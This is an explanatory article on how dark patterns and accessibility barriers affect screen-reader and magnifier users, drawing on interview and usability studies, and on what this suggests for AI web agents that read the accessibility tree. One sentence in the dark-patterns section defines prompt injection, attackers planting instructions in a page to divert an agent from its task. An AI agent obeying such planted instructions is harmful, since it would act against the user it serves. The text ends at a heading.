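# Deceptive design as screen-reader users meet it, and what it predicts for AI web agents

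## How screen readers and AI agents receive a web page

Blind people and many people with low vision use the web through a screen reader, software that turns a page's text and structure into speech or braille. They move through the page by keyboard or touch. A screen reader works from a structured text version of the page, which the browser maintains alongside the visual display. Many web agents (AI systems that read web pages and act on them for a user, for instance by buying something) work from the same text version, with or without a screenshot. Accessibility researchers have studied how manipulative designs, disguised advertisements, cookie notices and scams affect people who hear them read aloud. Their findings might help predict what will deceive agents that use the same text version, but this depends first on what screen-reader users and agents each receive.

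### The accessibility tree

When a browser loads a page, it turns the HTML into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text. It then builds a second tree from the DOM, the accessibility tree, for assistive technology. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties an object in this tree can have. The role is the kind of object it is, such as a button, checkbox or heading. The accessible name is the text that identifies it, such as "Read more" for a link that contains those words. The state records, for example, whether a checkbox is checked. A description can add an explanation where the name is too short to be clear.

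Most purely visual information is dropped before a page reaches the screen reader. *The Accessibility Tree*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, compares the result to a web page of the 1990s, with a few images, lots of links and perhaps a field and a button. The screen reader speaks this version, and when the user activates something, the command returns to the page by the same route. Ordinary HTML elements have built-in roles, but if an author styles a `div`, a plain container with no meaning of its own, to look exactly like a button, the screen reader can't identify it as one. Some pairings of browser and screen reader supplement the accessibility tree with the DOM, according to the web-design magazine A List Apart.

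An author can set an element's accessible name independently of the words on the screen. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2024), a working draft from the body that sets web standards, gives the order in which browsers look for the name. They first check `aria-labelledby`, an attribute that points to other elements whose text serves as the name, and then `aria-label`, a string that the author types in directly. Next they check HTML's own labels, such as an image's alt text or a form field's label, and then the text inside the element, for roles that allow it. They use a tooltip only as a last resort. The name is always a flat string of characters, so it is the same whether the text on the screen is large or small.

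Under the draft's rules, text hidden with `display:none` normally stays out of the tree. Text that has zero opacity, sits off the screen or is behind another object stays in, so a screen reader can read it aloud even though sighted visitors can't see it. `aria-hidden` removes visible text from the computation, so a screen reader can miss text that sighted visitors see.

ARIA is a set of HTML attributes, including `role` and those whose names begin with "aria", that set or change what the accessibility tree reports about an element. W3C's *Read Me First*, the opening page of its ARIA guide, likens some of them to a cloak. An `aria-label` on a link, for example, replaces the link's visible text for users of assistive technology. Other attributes only add information, such as `aria-pressed`, which records whether a mute button is on or off. ARIA does not make an element work. A `div` with the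 role of button and the words "Place Order" appears in the tree as a button, but pressing a key does nothing until the author writes the code for it. The guide warns about mistakes, but an author could use the same attributes to make the spoken page differ from the visible page on purpose.

### Moving through a page by ear, or through a magnifier

When left to read continuously, a screen reader follows the order of the code, regardless of the visual layout. Boise State University's *Reading Order in Web Content* describes a user who hears the "Submit" button before the instructions for the form. Few people listen from top to bottom, though. For its *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), the accessibility organisation WebAIM asked 1,780 respondents what they do first to find information on a long page. Of those who answered, 67.8% move through the headings, 12.5% use the Find command,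 9.7% read through the page, 6.7% go through the links and 3.4% go through landmarks (marked regions such as the navigation bar). WebAIM did not control the sample, and more than half of those who answered rated themselves advanced. This probably skews the results towards headings, since 72.1% of advanced users start with them, against 41.4% of beginners.

Screen reader users can jump between elements with single keystrokes. In NVDA, a widely used screen reader for Windows, K moves to the next link, B to the next button and X to the next checkbox, and another command opens a list of the page's links, headings and landmarks, according to WebAIM's table of shortcuts. These keys work in browse mode, and the user switches to focus mode to type into a form, as Deque University's *NVDA Keyboard Shortcuts* explains. A list of links is quick to search, but it leaves out the surrounding text, so a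 listener can't tell what a link called "Click Here" is for, as Houston Christian University's *Screen readers don't read content like you do* points out. Some experienced users raise the speech rate to 300 words a minute, according to WebAIM's *Designing for Screen Reader Compatibility*. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024), 38% of the respondents with disabilities also used braille output.

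Unlike a screen reader, a screen magnifier enlarges the rendered text and images, so its users keep colour, contrast and layout but lose the overview. At four times magnification, the display shows a sixteenth of the area it showed before. Magnifier users therefore remain open to tricks of colour and emphasis that speech leaves out. They can also miss a disclosure (the part of a page that states what something is or costs, such as an "Advertisement" label or a fee notice) because it sits just outside the enlarged area.

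### What an agent receives

Web agents work in a loop, which *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes as observe, plan and act. The agent collects data about the page, puts them in a prompt with the user's goal, gets the next action from a large language model, carries it out in the browser and starts again. The data can be a screenshot, HTML, the accessibility tree or a mixture of these.

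A screenshot preserves what a sighted visitor would notice, including which dialog lies on top of which, but an agent working from one can have trouble clicking precisely. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, tried ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025 and found that it struggled for minutes with a simple calendar whose cells measured 24 pixels. OpenAI does not disclose how Atlas works, so Vardanyan inferred from its behaviour that it reads screenshots. A common remedy is to find the clickable elements in the DOM and draw numbered boxes around them on the screenshot, so that the model can answer "click 5". On a page with hundreds of targets, the boxes overlap and make the screenshot unreadable.

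HTML contains much that an agent doesn't need. Vardanyan shows a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of markup, most of it wrappers and styling hooks. In the accessibility tree, the same field takes two entries: a heading, and a text box with its name, a description and the states "focusable focused required". Each entry has a reference number, and the agent types into the field by giving that number. Chrome DevTools MCP and Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which connect language models to a browser, both supply snapshots of this kind. Google's advice to developers in *Accessibility for agents* (Chrome for Developers, last updated May 2026) also describes agents reviewing the tree to identify interactive elements.

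Tree snapshots fail on badly made pages. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons in well-known form builders, as well as help text placed at the end of the document and not connected to its field. If the snapshot does not show which layer is in front, an agent may click something behind an open dialog. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw their contents on a canvas, which exposes no individual elements to the tree. Some systems therefore combine several kinds of input. WebVoyager, a research agent, combines screenshots with text. WebArena reads HTML and the accessibility tree, and the related VisualWebArena adds images. Vardanyan's own product sends tree snapshots and uses vision selectively. He reports about 85% success on a benchmark of browser challenges, compared with roughly 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. The figure comes from the vendor and covers the whole system,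 so it does not show how much the mixed input contributed.

When a screen-reader user and an agent draw on the same accessibility tree, the user moves through it one item at a time, in an order they choose, while the agent receives a snapshot of it as a block of text. In WebAIM's 2026 survey of screen-reader users, 40.6% of respondents said they commonly use AI for guidance in performing an online task, so the two groups overlap.

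### Dark patterns and scams

A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, is an interface design that leads people to act in ways they would otherwise object to. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the best-known count, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) crawled about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 shopping websites. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of the sites, about 11%, and sorted them into 15 types within seven categories. The totals below add up their counts by type.

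| Category | What it does | A type they found | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Hides or delays information to which the user would object | An extra product in the basket without consent | 26 |
| Urgency | Puts a deadline on a deal | Countdown timer | 481 |
| Misdirection | Steers a choice by visuals, language or emotion | A decline option that reads "No thanks, I like paying full price" | 270 |
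| Social proof | Points to what other customers do | "35 people added this item to cart" | 325 |
| Scarcity | Signals low stock or high demand | "Only 3 left in stock" | 679 |
| Obstruction | Makes an action harder than it should be | A subscription that customers can cancel only by telephone | 31 |
| Forced action | Demands something extra before the user can finish a task | Compulsory account | 6 |

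Nagging, which Gray and colleagues had earlier defined as repeating the same request, belongs with these but is not in the table. Ersoy and colleagues use a later scheme of five groups, in which "interface interference" covers much of misdirection and "social engineering" roughly covers urgency, scarcity and social proof.

The crawler clustered text and ignored colour and style, so the counts are biased toward patterns that consist of words. Mathur and colleagues call their total a lower bound partly for this reason. Patterns that consist of words are also the most likely to be preserved in an accessibility tree. Not every dark pattern contains a falsehood. Of 393 countdown timers, they could show that 157 were deceptive, because the timer restarted or the offer was still available after it ran out.

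Scams and dark patterns share some techniques, but different people are behind them. Ersoy and colleagues attribute dark patterns on websites to the sites' owners and to advertisers. A genuine shop may deliver the lamp a customer orders but use a pre-ticked box to add insurance. In a scam, the identity or the offer is false, as when a phishing page imitates a bank to collect passwords. A free trial that silently becomes a yearly charge is a borderline case. Checking who runs a site can expose the false bank but doesn't protect against the shop's pre-ticked box. In prompt injection, which differs from both, an attacker plants instructions in a page to divert an agent from its task.

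### One checkout page, four readers

In an invented example, a customer is about to pay $40 for a desk lamp in an online shop. A pre-ticked box under the lamp adds two years of breakdown insurance for $6.99. Further down, the shop offers membership of its discount club, with a large green button to join and a pale grey "No thanks" link below it. A clock at the top counts down the minutes for which the basket is "reserved" and restarts when it reaches zero. Near the bottom, three matching cards show products that go well with the lamp. The third is another company's advertisement, labelled only by a tiny "Ad" in the corner, which the stylesheet adds as a background image.

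Mathur and colleagues found close counterparts to the first three in their crawl: pre-selected checkboxes that added a USB charger (sneaking), a greyed opt-out that looked disabled but worked (misdirection), and a message that the cart would expire in ten minutes (urgency). None of their 15 types covers the fourth, although they mention disguised ads as a dark pattern known from other work.

| Part of the page | A sighted person sees | A screen reader says | A tree-reading agent receives | A screenshot-reading agent receives |
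|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance box | A small tick beside small type | "Checkbox, checked, add two-year insurance, $6.99" | `checkbox "Add two-year insurance, $6.99" checked` | A tick a few pixels wide |
| Club offer | A big green button, faint words beneath | "Join and save, button"; "No thanks, link" | `button "Join and save"`, `link "No thanks"` | The green button and the faint words |
| Countdown | Red digits running down | "Basket reserved for 9:41", when the user reaches it | `text "Basket reserved for 9:41"` | Red digits, standing still |
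| Advertisement | A third product card with a tiny "Ad" | "Warm LED bulbs, $8.99, link" | `link "Warm LED bulbs, $8.99"` | Three matching cards, the "Ad" if legible |

The exact wording varies with the software, and all of it assumes that the shop labelled its controls properly. If so, the pale link has the same standing as the green button in speech and in the accessibility tree. The tick becomes the word "checked". The advertisement is conveyed least well, because its disclosure was only a picture.

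How users navigate also affects what they hear. Someone who jumps from the heading "Your basket" to the heading "Payment" doesn't hear the insurance box, and someone who opens the list of links finds a "No thanks" with no indication of what it declines. The agent's snapshot includes the insurance box and the link in context, however the agent interprets them. The screen reader announces the clock's changing digits unprompted only if the shop marks them as a live region, an ARIA feature that the guide *Designing for Screen Readers* describes.

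Small changes to the code that are invisible on the screen would alter the table. If the stylesheet inserted "Ad" as generated text at the start of the link, the W3C rules would include it in the link's name without a space, giving "AdWarm LED bulbs". An agent that reads raw HTML might find a class name such as "sponsored-card", which neither the sighted customer nor the screen-reader user receives. On a screenshot with numbered boxes, the pale link's number would be as conspicuous as the green button's. A hybrid agent could get "checked" from the accessibility tree and "Ad" from the screenshot, if the model uses both. The customer with a magnifier sees everything the sighted customer sees, though perhaps not the tick and the total at the same time.

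## Access barriers that deceive without anyone intending it

Every control in the lamp shop's checkout had a correct label, but real pages often contain access barriers, which are faults that keep a user of assistive technology from perceiving or operating part of a page. If the box that adds the insurance has no label, a screen-reader user may pay $6.99 without hearing the word "insurance". The result is the same as if the shop had hidden the box on purpose.

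Lewis, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccessible and Deceptive*, expected to hear how access barriers make deliberate dark patterns worse for people who use screen readers, magnifiers or braille displays. Participants did describe this, but they also described designs that probably nobody had built to mislead, and that misled them only because of a barrier.

The researchers interviewed 16 people for about an hour each. Fifteen mainly used screen readers and one mainly used voice assistants. All were blind or had low vision except one chronically ill person, who uses a screen reader because of sensitivity to motion. The interviewer first asked about everyday access barriers, then explained what deceptive design is. Next, the interviewer asked about experiences with each of the seven categories that Mathur and colleagues had used for shopping sites. Participants could also say what the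 categories left out. Eleven then kept a diary for two weeks, adding 24 entries. The first author compared participants' accounts with the pages of the services they had named, though some pages had changed by then.

### Six patterns in the participants' accounts

Participants reported accessibility problems with five of the seven categories: sneaking, forced action, misdirection, obstruction and urgency. They also described nagging, which the interviewer had not introduced.

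Sneaking mostly resulted from missing labels. All 16 participants had met controls that their screen reader announced only as "button", as "unlabeled button" or not at all, for instance when they tried to remove items from a basket. Several had unintentionally subscribed to promotions because a pre-ticked box had no label. One woman said that during her physical therapy her screen reader sometimes failed to announce that a box was ticked, and that after trying to untick one she couldn't tell whether it had worked. A missing state is a separate fault from a missing label, because it hides whether the box is ticked rather than what it is for. In the lamp checkout, the spoken word "checked" revealed the insurance, and a listener would lose even that clue if the state were missing.

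Participants named reCAPTCHA v2 as an example of forced action. It asks visitors to prove they are not robots, for example by recognising images or distorted text. Its audio version is often muffled and noisy, which one participant thought was meant to discourage bots. Another had to listen several times before he could make it out.

The clearest case of misdirection came from a dental website where the submit and cancel buttons both had the label "submit", which misleads people who listen to the page. The woman who reported it said it trips her up every once in a while. Low-vision participants also described visual misdirection, such as a red sign-up button with white lettering above a "No thanks" in light blue on white. The pale lettering misleads people who use a magnifier.

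On the website of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, the only way one participant could find to close an advertisement was a button that took her to a page of snack offers. Lewis and colleagues class such cases as obstruction. Another participant recorded in a diary that Home Depot's unsubscribe link was at the very bottom of the page and far down the tab order, the sequence in which the Tab key moves through a page. Such links are commonly placed in footers, so this may be ordinary layout rather than a trick, but a keyboard user has to pass everything else to reach it.

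Countdowns that create urgency caused trouble when they were read aloud. On Ticketmaster, a blind man had to listen to a countdown while he typed in the numbers for his purchase. The site had probably marked the timer as a live region, which a developer may well do to help blind customers. But the same man said that an unannounced timer could leave him feeling that he was missing out, and other participants would have liked to hear the remaining time at intervals.

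The example of nagging came from Chordify, a website for learning the chords of songs. A pop-up advertisement appeared after every song. One participant could not easily dismiss it with her screen reader, so she refreshed the page each time and started the song over. Other participants said that advertisements pulled their screen reader away from the text, and that closing one could drop them in a different part of the page.

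Only some of these barriers deceive in the ordinary sense. The dental site's label gives the listener false information, and the silent tick box withholds information the listener needs, but a person stuck on an audio test knows exactly what the site requires and can't supply it. Lewis and colleagues include cases like the audio test because participants experienced them as deceptive, which is reasonable for a study of experience. But the claim that a barrier can deceive rests on the smaller group of cases in which somebody did something they would have objected to. Obstruction sometimes has this result too. One participant subscribed to an advertised "free" learning service, which turned out not to be free, because she could find no other way to dismiss the advertisement.

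No one described accessibility-related trouble with scarcity or social proof, although the interviewer introduced both. A likely reason is that these patterns mostly consist of short, fixed text. "Only 3 left in stock" is the same sentence on the screen and in speech, so access barriers have little to distort, and screen-reader users get the same persuasive message as everyone else. Lewis and colleagues do not draw this inference, and the lack of reports from 16 participants is weak evidence for it. It is consistent with the countdown timers, which are also text but caused trouble because the text kept changing. One participant raised a possible exception, in which a check mark might tell sighted readers that a company had paid for a review but her screen reader would not convey this, so she would hear the praise without the disclosure.

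### What the barriers cost

The most direct financial loss came when a woman with limited vision in one eye tried to message her Uber driver. The app had moved the cancel button and given it the same colour and shape as the message button, and VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, announced it only as "button". She cancelled the ride by mistake and paid a cancellation fee. Another participant said food delivery services sometimes pre-selected a tip of 20% or 25%, so she had to go back and look for it. Some participants also paid for sighted help, an expense sighted customers do not have.

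Participants spent much of their mental effort working out what the page had not conveyed. A man with 33 years of experience said that if a page ought to have a submit button and his screen reader announces "graphic 32 button", that is probably the one. Another participant assumed that an unlabelled field after "username" was for the password. These guesses are sensible and work as long as the page follows convention. When it doesn't, users can mislabel a button or field because of what they expect to find there. Others had to follow a reading order that jumped to the bottom of the page and back, or remember a card number while a timer read out other numbers.

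The accounts of lost time are rougher, because nobody measured it. One woman estimated that a sighted person needs 20 seconds to enter a name and an email address, while she might check her entries letter by letter. Time limits make the delay worse, because the site gives everyone the same ten or fifteen minutes. Lewis and colleagues also describe three emotional harms: uncertainty, a loss of agency and frustration. Frustration often led people to give up the task. Sites can lose sales as well. One man said he probably wouldn't buy anything from a website whose payment page was inaccessible.

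These findings rest on what people remembered and chose to tell, and Lewis and colleagues warn of recall bias. They did not design the diary to capture every encounter, so they draw no conclusions about how often people meet these patterns. The interviewer explained deceptive design before asking for examples, which may have encouraged people to report ordinary accessibility complaints as deceptive design, although nagging came up without a prompt. Thirteen of the 16 had used their technology for ten years or more, and less practised users may fare worse. The study had no sighted group for comparison.

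People can only report a deception they have noticed. Someone who never heard about the insurance and never checked the bill can't record it in a diary. One participant said she might be missing some dark patterns. Interviews therefore probably overreport irritations, which are memorable, and underreport successful deceptions. Observing people as they use an app avoids part of this problem. *Revealed or Reinforced* (2026) did this with 18 blind and low-vision participants and an app built for the study.

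For *Deceptive Design And Disability*, a master's thesis at the University of Central Florida, Metz (2026) interviewed nine people about checkouts, subscriptions, software downloads and permission prompts on phones. They described played-down fees, pre-selected add-ons, fake download buttons and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Sighted people encounter all of these too, but impaired sight mattered most when participants tried to protect themselves. Defences such as reviewing the total or unticking a box in time tended to fail when the page was visually unclear, obscured a disclosure or made a choice hard to reverse. The thesis thus supports the view that barriers make existing dark patterns worse, more than the view that a barrier can itself be a dark pattern. Metz's claim that people with impaired vision are at greater risk is plausible, but nine interviews cannot measure how much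 greater.

Shi, Tian and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Accessibility Becomes a Trap*, a six-page paper in the CSCW companion proceedings. According to Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, they show that access barriers on mobile interfaces can become dark patterns specific to screen readers, including focus hijacking and label deprivation. The focus is the place on the page where a key press or tap takes effect. If an interface moves it unasked, as the pop-up advertisements did to the interview participants, users may activate something they didn't intend. If a control has no label, they have to guess what it does.

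"Hijacking" and "deprivation" suggest that someone is to blame, but accessibility researchers have long recorded the same faults in neutral terms. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), which presents a method for detecting navigation failures, lists focus traps and misleading labels among the problems that earlier user studies documented. In that paper, the seriousness of a fault depends on what the user can do next, whatever the designer's motives. A user who loses the focus may recover if the next control is easy to find, but gets stuck if a change to the page leaves no position that they can identify.

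### Whether deception needs intent

Researchers disagree about whether a design can be a dark pattern by accident. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024) defines dark patterns as malicious designs, cleverly crafted to make users act in ways that benefit the service provider. *Deceptive Pattern Outcomes*, an unsigned working document about testing web pages, defines a deceptive pattern as a deliberate attempt to force users down a path, and distinguishes it from poor design and "unintentional blockers". Some earlier work that Mathur and colleagues review also used a separate word, "antipatterns", for designs with unintended side effects on behaviour.

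Mansur and Salma (2023), who present *AidUI*, a system that recognises dark patterns automatically, write that a deceptive design can be intentional, to benefit the service, or unintentional, "through complicit design practices". *Deceptive Patterns*, an unsigned working document, counts a dialog that fails to move the focus to its next screen as a potential deceptive pattern that harms disabled people, even though the failure may be only a programming oversight.

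Suppose two shops use the same order form, with one button that reads "Continue with insurance" and another that reads "Continue without insurance". The button that adds the insurance has an `aria-label` that says only "Continue", so a screen-reader user hears "Continue, button", presses it and buys the insurance. At the careless shop, a developer copied the button from an earlier page, changed the words on the screen and forgot the label. At the dishonest shop, the owner asked for the label, knowing that sighted customers would never notice it. The dishonest shop is practising targeted deception, meaning deception built for one kind of reader.

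Whether the shop owner meant to deceive makes no difference to the next customer. The two forms have identical code, so both customers hear "Continue" and both lose $6.99. An AI agent that read the accessibility tree would also receive "Continue" from either shop. Once we know what is on the page, knowing the owner's intent doesn't help predict who will buy insurance they did not want.

Intent does matter for predicting what the page will look like next month. The careless shop will probably correct the label once a customer complains, while the dishonest shop has a reason to replace it with another misleading one. Across a whole site, some careless errors help the shop and others cost it money, but deliberate errors should nearly always favour it. The dental website looks careless by this test, because a patient who presses the mislabelled cancel button while trying to send a form loses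 the form, which has no obvious benefit for the dentist.

A customer who sees one page on one day cannot run such a test. Judging is even harder for screen-reader users, who cannot always tell whether information is absent, has changed or is just inaccessible, as *Coral* (2026) notes from earlier research. This may be partly why the interview participants often did not distinguish between designs meant to deceive them and designs that did so unintentionally.

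Outsiders also have trouble telling deception from error, because honest mistakes are so common. WebAIM's automated scan of the top million home pages, cited by Clarke and Mehrnezhad, found that 95.9% had detectable failures under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible pages. Even a developer who checks for faults may miss a bad label. *ScreenAudit* (2025) analyses reports by students who had tested apps with both an automated checker and TalkBack, the Android screen reader. Some missing and improper button labels came to light only with TalkBack. Most checkers examine fixed screens, so they miss barriers that appear only when someone operates an app, according to Wobbrock and his co-authors, who built a testing tool called TaskAudit. Because faults are so widespread and easy to overlook, a single wrong label is weak evidence of bad faith.

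Comparing versions of a service can reveal more about a developer's intent. In *A Comparative Study of Dark Patterns Across Mobile and Web Modalities*, Gunawan, Pradeep and colleagues consider a developer who could use a dark pattern on both a website and an app but uses it only in the app. They ask whether this suggests that the developer cares more about the app or thinks its users are easier to manipulate. The same question applies to a label that misleads only when a screen reader speaks it, but the answer is less clear because many developers never listen to their pages, and neglect would produce the same mismatch.

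There are still good reasons to keep intent in the definition. If every fault that leads someone to an unwanted action is a dark pattern, a dentist who forgot to change a label belongs in the same class as a shop that hides its fees. The two also need different remedies. Lewis and colleagues suggest that if an unlabelled box adds shipping insurance to the basket, an accessibility checker could report the missing label and also warn that the box works as sneaking, so that the developer fixes it first. The warning would help a careless shop but would not stop a dishonest one. The case against requiring intent is mainly practical, because intent is hard to prove and a shop that profits from a bad label can always claim that it never tested the page. Lewis and colleagues also point out that accessibility rules do not accept poor design as an excuse, and they see no reason why rules on deception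 should.

Lawmakers have tended to define dark patterns more by effect than by intent. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as Lewis and colleagues quote it, defines them as practices on online platforms that materially distort or impair users' ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". Under the regulations for California's privacy law, an interface is a dark pattern if its effect is to substantially subvert or impair autonomy, decision-making or choice. The business's intent is "not determinative" but is still a factor. If a business meant no harm but knows about the effect and does not remedy it, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance can also count against the business.

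The California wording fits the two shops well, although privacy rules may not cover an insurance button. Both effect and intent count against the dishonest shop, while only effect counts against the careless one at first. Once a blind customer has written in to complain, the careless shop knows about the problem, and if it leaves the label unchanged, its position starts to resemble the dishonest shop's. Under the European wording, a material effect is enough, regardless of what the shop intended or knew.

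Neither passage settles whose choices a regulator should consider. The label "Continue" impairs the decisions of nearly everyone who hears the page, but not those of the typical visitor, who reads the words on the screen. Lewis and colleagues conclude that inattention to accessibility is effectively deceptive, particularly where rules already apply, as with unsubscribing from a paid service or labelling advertisements. That conclusion holds in law only if regulators judge a page by its effect on the people who hear it.

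## When a screen reader strengthens a dark pattern and when it exposes one

Interviews about real websites can't easily separate a dark pattern from the accessibility faults around it. When a blind customer pays for insurance she never heard about, the shop may have ticked the box in advance, failed to label it, or both, and her description of the purchase won't show which. Agata Stanczyk and four colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Revealed or Reinforced* by building SocialGram, a mock social-media app with labelled controls and six dark patterns. They observed 18 blind and low-vision people as they opened an account and then deleted it.

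### The app and its six dark patterns

The sign-up screens preselected the most expensive subscription, at $15.99 a month, which the researchers call a bad default. Users had to accept both the terms and conditions and the subscription plan to continue (forced action). Some subscription buttons stood out, while alternatives were smaller (false hierarchy).

Deleting the account took several confirmation screens, and users had to type the word "DELETE" in capitals (obstruction). Along the way, they met repeated offers to pause the account instead (nagging) and a warning that all their memories would be lost. The warning is confirmshaming, emotional wording meant to change a user's mind. The researchers took the idea for this sequence from an analysis of Amazon's "Iliad Flow", a long cancellation process.

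The researchers gave every button and checkbox a label that TalkBack could speak, and checked the reading order by hand. A pilot with four people found unlabelled back buttons and navigation items that TalkBack did not read properly, and the team made repairs before the main study. Some faults probably remained, because one blind participant said that TalkBack left out some graphics and that a switch sometimes came before its label and sometimes after it. The study therefore reduces the influence of access barriers but does not eliminate it.

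Eleven participants used a screen reader and seven used magnification. The researchers described the session as a usability study and explained the dark patterns only at the end, so participants did not start the tasks looking for tricks. All of them used a borrowed Android phone. Ten of the 11 screen-reader users normally use VoiceOver on an iPhone and had only a short warm-up with TalkBack, Android's screen reader, which has different gestures and announcements. Five of the seven magnifier users already had Android phones.

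### What participants noticed and how long they took

After the tasks, participants answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to six statements, each describing one of the patterns. Only "Yes" counted as noticing it.

| Dark pattern | Screen reader (of 11) | Magnifier (of 7) | All (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced action | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Obstruction | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Nagging | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Confirmshaming | 7 | 4 | 11 |
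| False hierarchy | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Bad default | 4 | 2 | 6 |

People mostly noticed the patterns that blocked them. They couldn't sign up without accepting the terms or delete the account without typing the word. The fewest people noticed the preselected plan, which didn't block anyone but would have charged them every month in a real app.

The counts show how many participants noticed each pattern. They are not susceptibility rates, which would give the share of people who did what the pattern was built to produce. Seventeen people noticed the forced action, for example, but all of them had to accept it to complete the sign-up. The researchers do not report how many participants kept the $15.99 plan. The questionnaire may also have prompted some participants' memories, because each statement described the trick in question. The statement for false hierarchy combined two questions, whether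 one option was visually more prominent and whether it influenced their selection, and a person without sight can hardly answer the first.

Screen-reader users took about 29 minutes on average for the whole session, and magnifier users about 21. Unfamiliarity with TalkBack could explain part of this gap, but it does not readily explain why the gap was wider for deleting the account than for signing up. Screen-reader users took about 14 minutes to sign up, against 11 for magnifier users (roughly 30% longer), and about 13 minutes to delete the account, against 8 (roughly 70% longer). Unfamiliarity would slow people down in both tasks, and probably more in the first. The wider gap for deletion fits the idea that listening makes a long series of confirmation screens especially slow.

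It does not prove the idea, because nobody used an honest version of SocialGram. Deleting an account on a single clear page would also take longer with a screen reader, so we can't tell how much of the extra time came from the dark patterns. The researchers also excluded three people who left tasks unfinished or answers incomplete. If any of them got stuck while deleting the account, excluding them removed the cases in which obstruction worked best.

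Eight sighted people did the same tasks without assistive technology. The researchers call this group an exploratory baseline. It is not a control group, because they recruited its members separately, did not control the sampling and did not pay them, whereas the other participants received €25 an hour. Differences in age, Android experience or motivation could affect the times. The researchers also report no recognition counts for the sighted group, so we can't tell whether sighted people would have noticed the preselected plan more or less often than the screen-reader users did.

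### Hidden states read aloud

One blind man said he noticed the bad default because TalkBack announced that the button was not on "free". According to Stanczyk and colleagues, a person looking at the screen could not tell that the subscription plan's text was selectable, but TalkBack announced it as a button.

Speech can expose a tick that a designer has made small and pale so that people overlook it. The screen reader says "checked" in the same voice it uses for everything else, provided that the state is in the accessibility tree. To hide the tick from a listener too, the designer would have to omit or falsify the state, which is a more deliberate step than choosing a light grey.

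Yet only four of the 11 screen-reader users reported noticing the default. The study does not explain why the other seven did not. They may not have landed on the control, heard the announcement to the end or realised that it involved money. Ten of the 11 were also listening to a screen reader whose phrasing they did not know. Some may have noticed the plan but forgotten it by the time they answered the questionnaire, after two long tasks, or may have chosen "Maybe".

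Attention to prices probably helps. One woman in the study by Lewis and colleagues said she makes sure to listen for whether a box is ticked when it concerns "a protection plan or something extra that I have to pay for". She would probably catch the insurance in the lamp shop, because she would be listening when the screen reader announced whether the box was ticked.

The study supports the claim that a screen reader can expose a preselected plan, but gives no reason to rely on it doing so. It also doesn't show that speech reveals a bad default more often than magnification does. The rates were 36% for screen-reader users (four of 11) and 29% for magnifier users (two of seven), and the order would have reversed if one screen-reader user had answered differently.

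### How listening lengthens obstruction

Participants described why deletion was difficult, which the times alone don't show. A blind woman said there were so many steps that "you almost end up tapping the wrong thing" from tiredness or lost concentration. She also thought she might press "I have changed my mind" before she knew what she was doing. Another participant said TalkBack read everything, but she still didn't know whether she was on the button. A blind man was afraid to swipe or try anything in case he had to start over.

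A sighted user can glance at a confirmation screen, see three buttons and pick one. A screen-reader user has to listen to a series of announcements to learn the same options, then remember where the right button was. Every extra screen repeats this work and adds another chance to press the button that keeps the account. Obstruction can therefore keep an account open either by wearing people out until they stop trying to cancel or by leading them to press the wrong button.

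Magnification also added effort. One man with low vision at first missed the instruction to type the word in capitals, which was in very small blue letters at the bottom of the screen. When he zoomed in, the whole display moved and he lost what he was looking for. A woman had to zoom and search again each time a dialog reappeared. The content of the nagging may have mattered less to her than the work of finding how to dismiss it.

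Experience made some difference. The woman who described the risk of tapping the wrong thing had received training from her employer in avoiding such tricks. She always looked for a close or cancel button, and nothing in the deletion process surprised her, though it still tired her.

### Assistive amplification on the checkout page

Stanczyk and colleagues define assistive amplification as a process in which structural properties of assistive interaction, such as sequential reading or a reduced view of the screen, increase users' exposure to manipulative designs and the effort users spend resisting them. "Exposure" here means that more of the manipulation reaches the user, which is nearly the opposite of a screen reader exposing a trick. In their introduction, however, they use the term for revealing manipulation as well as intensifying it, and Clarke and Mehrnezhad adopt this wider sense.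 The narrower definition is more useful because a term that covers both effects can't be used to predict either.

The definition also doesn't require the manipulation to succeed. If a screen-reader user takes twice as long as a sighted customer to refuse an offer, that counts as assistive amplification, even though the shop gained nothing.

The pre-ticked insurance box on the lamp shop's checkout page does not clearly meet the definition. A screen-reader user who reaches the box can clear it with one key, and may be better off than a sighted customer who doesn't notice it is ticked. She may skip the box by jumping between headings, but a sighted customer in a hurry may miss it too. There is a stronger case that a customer using a screen magnifier is worse off, because the box and the total may never be on the screen together.

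The clock meets the definition if it is a live region, because the screen reader then interrupts the customer with updates while she types her card number, whereas a sighted customer can look away. If the clock is not a live region, there is little for the screen reader to amplify.

Suppose the customer accepts the club offer and later wants to leave. On an honest site, she would open one page, pass ten items of text and buttons, and press "Cancel membership". The lamp shop makes her go through four such pages. For a sighted member, the three extra pages mean three more glances and clicks. A member who swipes through the items one by one also has to make three more presses, but she must get past 30 more items as well, and this is how the screen reader amplifies the dark pattern. She can reduce that number by jumping between buttons, but then she hears less of each page's text.

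Stanczyk and colleagues suggest that large differences in time, navigation steps or risk of error between people with and without assistive technology can signal manipulative structures, even where a page has no explicit accessibility bugs. Such a difference is weak evidence on its own, because a long tax form would produce it too, without any manipulation. It becomes evidence against the design when a shorter, honest process would have done the same job and narrowed the gap.

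### Does losing visual emphasis protect a reader?

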